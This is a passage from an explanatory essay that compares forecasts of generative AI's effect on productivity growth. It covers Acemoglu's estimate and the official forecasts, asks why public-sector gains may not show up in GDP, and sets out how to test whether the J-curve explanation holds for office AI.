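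Evaluation lag affects two of these numbers. The 27% is the average of a 40% saving in an experiment on writing with an early version of ChatGPT and a 14% gain among the American support staff with their GPT-3 assistant. He therefore bases his forecast for the decade after 2024 on savings from tools of 2020 to 2023. The 23% comes from a study of when it would pay a firm to build a computer vision system, meaning software that interprets images, so it is a poor guide to an office assistant with a cheap monthly licence.

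Correcting for old tools would raise Acemoglu's forecast. But he took the 40% figure from a controlled experiment, and gains usually shrink in ordinary offices. Correcting for that would lower the forecast, so the two errors partly cancel.

### Why other forecasts are higher

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with a range of values from other research. Their results ran from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68. The table compares the highest values they used with Acemoglu's. Its last column shows what his ten-year total of 0.66% would become if he changed only that row's value.

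| Term | Acemoglu | Highest values | Acemoglu's total with this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could do | 19.9% | 68% | 2.3% |
| Share of them worth doing with AI | 23% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | | | 12.4% |

No single change raises the total above 2.3%, but together the changes make it almost nineteen times as large. Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks organizations will hand to AI, and trials that measure time saved per task provide no evidence on that. The 80% figure is based on the assumption that falling computing costs will make AI worth using for most of the tasks it can do.

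Official forecasts have mostly been near the low end of the range. In November 2025 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the forecasts for the government's budget, assumed that AI would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by 2030. In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office projected that generative AI would raise total factor productivity by about 1% over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, had earlier estimated a gain of 1.5% by 2035, assuming that the saving per task would start near 25% and grow as the technology improved.

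The OECD, a research body funded by mostly rich governments, expects a larger effect than Acemoglu does. In 2025 it estimated that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the countries best placed to use it, such as the US and the UK. It assumed faster adoption and counted tasks that AI can do with the help of additional software. Part of the gap also comes from measuring output per worker, which rises by more than total factor productivity because firms respond to better technology by buying more equipment.

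Anthropic's estimate in late 2025 was higher still, at 1.8 points a year for a decade. The company analyzed about 100,000 conversations with its Claude models and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person. The typical time saving was about 80%, three times Acemoglu's figure. When Anthropic later accounted for tasks that Claude had failed, its estimate fell to about 1 point a year. As in METR's study of coding sessions, this estimate depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

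*contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu excludes the channels that could matter most, especially AI's use in research. It argues that even a moderate shift towards computing-intensive research could double productivity growth. This is a fair criticism of the claim to cover AI's whole economic effect, because the formula only represents AI as making existing tasks cheaper. It can't represent a new drug or a new industry, whatever numbers go into it. The criticism matters less for office work, because a benefits decision is the same product with or without AI.

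The formula can also overstate gains, because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. If AI made a tenth of an office's work free, the other nine tenths would still cost as much as before, so the office could produce at most about 11% more with the same budget, even if the tool improved further.

### Errors in both directions

A forecaster who takes flat early figures as a sign that AI has failed will underestimate its effect. The Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts an effect of 0.2 points a year, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised a single quarter's growth by 0.7 points. Aghion and Bunel's median forecast is about the size of that revision. For the next few years, almost any of these forecasts could be right without the effect being visible in the national totals.

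The same forecaster may treat an old trial's results as a permanent limit. The Irish bank's staff did worse on data analysis with GPT-4o, and the Department for Business and Trade's testers did worse in Excel with the 2024 version of Copilot. Anyone who put those results into the formula would set the saving on spreadsheets at zero for the next ten years.

Multiplying self-reported savings across a workforce can overstate AI's economic effect. In 2025 Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in research published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that American users of generative AI thought they saved 5.4% of their working hours. Including people who didn't use it reduced the saving to 1.4% of all hours, which they calculated could raise the nation's productivity by 1.1%. That estimate depends on workers having judged their savings correctly and used the time productively.

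Less careful arithmetic produces much larger errors. The Government Digital Service's figure of 26 minutes saved a day is 5.9% of working time. If a forecaster applies that percentage to the whole economy, but only half of all work is office work, half of office staff use the tool, and half of the time they save is put to good use, the true gain is 0.7%, about an eighth of the forecast. None of these corrections is extreme, and a survey of licence holders can't supply the evidence for any of them.

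These errors don't reliably offset each other. Governments tend to plan savings using self-reports from their own pilots, and may then judge the programme a failure when national statistics don't change. An agency could overspend on licences in one year and abandon a useful tool two years later, because it based both decisions on measures that weren't suited to them.

### Why government gains may never reach GDP

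National forecasts usually count officials' work among the tasks that AI can speed up. Public services make up about a fifth of UK GDP, and the ONS values about 38% of their output by what it costs to produce. Roughly 8% of the economy can therefore become more efficient without any measured gain. If AI raised true productivity by 1% everywhere, measured productivity would rise by about 0.92%.

A larger obstacle is that most of these offices are small parts of the economy. Benefits administration is about 0.3% of GDP, so a tool that made it 10% more productive would add about 0.03% to GDP even if statisticians recorded all the gain.

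Some gains appear in the national accounts but not in an agency's productivity. If a planning office approves a factory six months sooner, the extra output is counted as the manufacturer's. If an agency needs fewer clerks and the people it would have hired work for private firms instead, those firms record what these workers produce. The 22 minutes that Indian workers saved each time they collected a payment would not appear in either measure, because GDP doesn't include the time people spend waiting for money they are owed.

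A small effect on GDP is therefore poor evidence that a government tool has failed. A ministry also can't justify a tool by quoting a national forecast, because it would need evidence from its own records that the public was getting a better or cheaper service.

### The latest figures and the argument over AI

US productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Analysts had expected 2.8%. Manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3%. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Together with the 2.1% rate in the second quarter, these figures imply that growth averaged only about 1.4% a year in the two quarters before that.

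A rate of 2.1% is about 0.6 points above the roughly 1.5% a year at which US productivity grew for much of the period after 2004, and well below the nearly 3% of 1995 to 2004. If AI is adding the 0.1 or 0.2 points that official forecasters assume, it accounts for between a sixth and a third of the 0.6-point difference.

Brynjolfsson thinks AI's share is larger. In February 2026 he argued in the *Financial Times* that the US was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the harvest phase. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade. In the same month, Nicholas Bloom and other economists published *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The survey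 makes it harder to credit AI with most of the improvement by early 2026, but it doesn't refute Brynjolfsson, because executives may not notice a gain of 1%.

The third-quarter figures don't show whether AI has made office work more efficient. Strong growth outside manufacturing is what we would expect if AI helps offices most, but a good quarter in retail could also explain it. Output per hour rises when firms give workers more equipment, so heavy spending on computing can raise it before anyone works more efficiently. The next revision is also likely to change the growth figure for a single quarter.

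The data for British public services are even less conclusive. The 0.3% rise in the year to June 2026 is far smaller than the margin of error around the ONS's estimate for 2025, so it is consistent with either a useful gain from AI or a loss.

### When the J-curve becomes an excuse

Flat figures after a large purchase of AI licences fit both the early part of a J-curve and a tool that doesn't help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that a technology's promise may be unfounded, and describe their own explanation as one among several. To distinguish the two cases, an agency can look for the particular kind of spending that a J-curve requires.

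In the invented office, the staff gave up 5 units of output to redesign their procedures. If the office has 100 staff, the redesign must have taken about five years of one person's work, which should appear in time records or project plans. An agency that handed out licences and changed nothing else has made no hidden investment, so it has no delayed gain to wait for.

The same check works for a country. A 1% gain in true output can go unmeasured only if firms' uncounted investment has risen by about 1% of output. In the United States that is around $300 billion a year of training, redesign and lost working time. If AI's benefits are large but unmeasured, firms must therefore be spending very large sums on adapting to it, which surveys of firms could test.

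The redesign also has to produce gains within a set time. British establishments showed higher returns on computers two or three years after an American takeover. Offices can rearrange their work more easily than factories could be rebuilt around electric motors, so three years is a reasonable limit for a single office. Agencies that began using Copilot in late 2024 and reorganized soon afterwards should show a gain in their records by the end of 2027. If they can't, and similar offices that didn't reorganize did just as well, the J-curve doesn't explain the lack of gains there.

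An answer from national statistics will take longer. The ONS published its full estimates for 2023 in March 2026, so on the same timetable its estimates for 2027 would appear in March 2030. By about then, industries that spent heavily on both AI and reorganization should have grown faster than those that spent little. If they haven't, it would be hard to keep defending the J-curve for office AI without assuming that its gains could take forty years to appear, as the dynamo's did.

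When new models come out often, defenders can keep postponing the deadline, because each release can justify another redesign. If the office loses 5 units of output to adapting every year, its output will be 105 in each later year instead of 110, a lasting gain of 5%. That lost output recurs like the licence fee and should count against the tool in any forecast.
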